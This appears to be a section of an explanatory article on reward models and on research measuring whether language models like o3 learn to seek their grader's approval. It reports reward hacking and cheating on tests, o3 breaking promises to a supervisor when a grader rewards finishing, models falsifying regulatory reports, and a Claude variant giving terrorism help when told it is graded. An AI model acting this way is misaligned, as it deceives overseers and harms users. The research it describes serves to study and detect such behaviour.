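Here r is the score the network gives an answer, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. This is the noisily rational formula from earlier with two options and β set to 1. If y₁ scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that people choose it is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts θ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The network can then score answers that nobody has compared, and those scores serve as the reward for the language model.

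The formula is also a rather rigid observation model φ, because it assumes that only the true reward influences people's choices. If people tend to prefer a confident tone, or see only part of what a program did, the network will learn to reward confidence or the appearance of good work, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this.

### How sure is the reward model?

A single fitted network gives each answer a score with no margin of error. If two answers get equal scores, they may be equally good, or the training data may have contained nothing relevant to them. Developers need to know which, because paying people to compare answers is expensive and some comparisons are much more informative than others.

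One option is to train an ensemble and see where its members disagree. The expected information from asking a person about a pair of answers is then

IG = H(average p) − average H(p)

where each member supplies its own probability p that the person will prefer the first answer, and H is entropy in bits. This is the information gain described earlier, with the ensemble standing in for the agent's belief. The table shows three pairs and the probabilities that four networks might give them.

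| Pair of answers | Probabilities from the four networks | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical answers | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| A blunt answer and a tactful one | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| A long wrong answer and a short correct one | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |

A person's choice between the blunt answer and the tactful one would favour some of the four networks over others, while a choice between the identical answers wouldn't, because all four already give each one a 50% chance of being chosen. A developer who picked the pairs closest to 50% would treat both pairs as equally worth asking about.

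The method can fail on long wrong answers. If the longer answer was nearly always the correct one in the comparisons so far, all four networks could have learned to reward length. A few labels on pairs where the shorter answer is correct would expose the error, but the rule gives those labels no value because the networks agree. Developers can choose some comparisons at random, though this is a weak defence against rare errors. If the shorter answer is correct in 2% of pairs, 50 random pairs have a 36% chance of including none of them.

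A Bayesian last layer is cheaper than an ensemble and can sometimes catch this error. Most of the network stays fixed and turns each answer into a list of features. The score is a weighted sum of those features, and the developers keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best set. If d is the difference between two answers' features, the uncertainty about the difference in their scores is

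variance = dᵀ Σ d

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are linked.

Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its correctness and length, and the two weights start out independent, each with a variance of 1. People then judge 100 pairs in which one answer is both more correct and longer, by one unit each, and they choose that answer about 72% of the time. With the usual approximation, the standard deviation of the score difference for another such pair falls from 1.41 to 0.22. It stays at 1.41 for a pair in which the more correct answer is shorter by the same amounts, because the judgments constrain only the sum of the two weights. The developers can therefore learn more by requesting comparisons of this second kind next.

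This works only because the network represents length and correctness separately. If its earlier layers had merged them into one feature, such as "looks thorough", the last layer could not represent uncertainty about whether people value length or correctness.

Choosing the comparisons that seem most informative can also waste labels. The top 100 pairs could be near copies of one another, so that the first label supplies most of what the other 99 would. Or they may involve answers that the language model would never give, so labelling them would be useless. Developers can reduce the first problem by choosing varied batches and the second by drawing the answers from the current model.

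Errors that the whole ensemble shares do more damage once the language model trains on the scores, because training pushes it towards answers that the reward model overrates. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement lowers the scores where the networks differ, but it has no effect on an answer that they all overrate equally.

### Does the model track its grader?

For programming and mathematics, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check, such as a set of code tests, supplies the reward. The check is a type of grader, which is any process that scores the model's output. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two outcomes are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

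Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. The model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones.

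Putting the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, a model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the claims into training by fine-tuning the model (giving an already trained model further training) on generated documents. They generated about 4,600 documents for each set of claims, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred but not how AI models responded, so the model couldn't copy a described response.

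Their first version used one party's preference at a time, and it failed. When the documents said that EU law required a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style too. They solved this by teaching each model two opposing preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the language Python, and that users prefer loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

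gap = rate(grader for, users against) − rate(grader against, users for)

where "rate" is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the gap is positive, the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model, for instance, had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this reflects weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

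They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, six pairings of the four parties, and both directions, and then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

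On average, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The next test was about honesty, a more serious matter than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

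| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the two beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. When the late version learned that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before the fine-tuning. So the documents made it more honest mainly when the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

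Højmark and colleagues examined whether the rise occurs because later versions are better at absorbing documents, or because they reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. They concluded that neither explanation adequately accounts for it. They can't rule out that some unnoticed quirk of the documents favours one party, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. The honesty documents also described situations similar to those in the test.

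The results cover one training run and a limited range of tasks, and at least one other model doesn't seem to behave the same way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, but a failed replication can't show which. The result is still evidence against the idea that RLVR always makes a model favour its grader.

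The method also can't show why a model follows its grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified and so keep some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

Low rates of cheating don't rule out reward-seeking either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. These results are good news about cheating, but a reward-seeking model that expected a penalty for cheating would also get a low score.

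### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If o3 did become more reward-seeking, the next question is what in its training caused this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

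An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explains the reasoning with a toy model. On any task, a language model can think about what the grader rewards or use skills specific to that task. If thinking about the grader earns more reward at first, training makes it more common. Meanwhile, the task-specific skills improve, and once they catch up, thinking about the grader no longer has an advantage.

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader. Those attempts earn 0.9 on average and the others earn 0.6, and each round of training scales how common each kind is by its average reward. The odds of thinking about the grader then rise by half each round. Suppose also that after three rounds in an environment, the other attempts there earn 0.9 too. If the model spends 30 rounds in a single environment, thinking about the grader stops spreading at about 3% of attempts. If it spends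 three rounds in each of ten environments, and has to learn each one's specific skills from scratch, the advantage lasts for all 30 rounds and thinking about the grader ends up in more than 99.9% of attempts.

That example assumes that the habit of thinking about the grader carries over perfectly between environments and specific skills don't carry over at all. Real skills overlap, so the effect should be weaker. *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking still wins with enough variety if it has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. The essay warns against taking the details of its model too seriously.

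The evidence is stronger for the general mathematics of selection than for this application of it. Apollo Research tested its framework on several models and training methods. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that separates selection for a trait from changes in the trait itself. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They held each attempt's feature scores fixed, so only selection could change the averages. Whether a feature's average rose or fell was associated with whether the feature initially correlated with correct answers, though the size of the change differed between features.

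The study of o3 compared different amounts of training within one run, not varied training with narrow training. Its results fit the prediction about variety, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that any long run of reinforcement learning has this effect.

### How far does the Bayesian picture apply?

The developers' side fits this framework fairly well. A learned reward model has an explicit likelihood for people's choices, and an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer gives a rough posterior. The main difference is that developers usually fix φ in advance, so their uncertainty covers what people want but not how people's choices might be misleading.

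The language model's side is more complicated, because training can affect what it does without giving it any beliefs about reward. Redwood Research, in its work on how training selects behaviour, compares this selection to Bayesian updating. In the simplest version, the two have the same form:

new share = old share × reward / average reward

The old share acts as the prior, and a pattern of behaviour that never occurs can't spread, just as a hypothesis with zero probability can't become more likely. But selection multiplies the old share by how much reward the pattern earned, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. A pattern can therefore spread without containing any information about where the reward comes from. This is Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal.

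Some models do seem to represent their graders, however. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations for environments that are easier or harder to exploit. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The late version of o3 sometimes reasoned step by step about whether a grader would pass its work, which is close to explicitly inferring a hidden reward.

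None of this shows that the models weigh probabilities as a Bayesian agent would. The contrastive test compares two opposite beliefs, both presented as established fact. It doesn't measure whether the models respond less strongly when they are only 60% sure of what the grader rewards, as a Bayesian agent should.

A simpler mechanism, a learned habit triggered by signs of grading, could also explain much of the behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism. It could be led to give such help when it was told in a prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This experiment can't show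 whether the model inferred that misbehaviour would earn reward or had only learned the habit.
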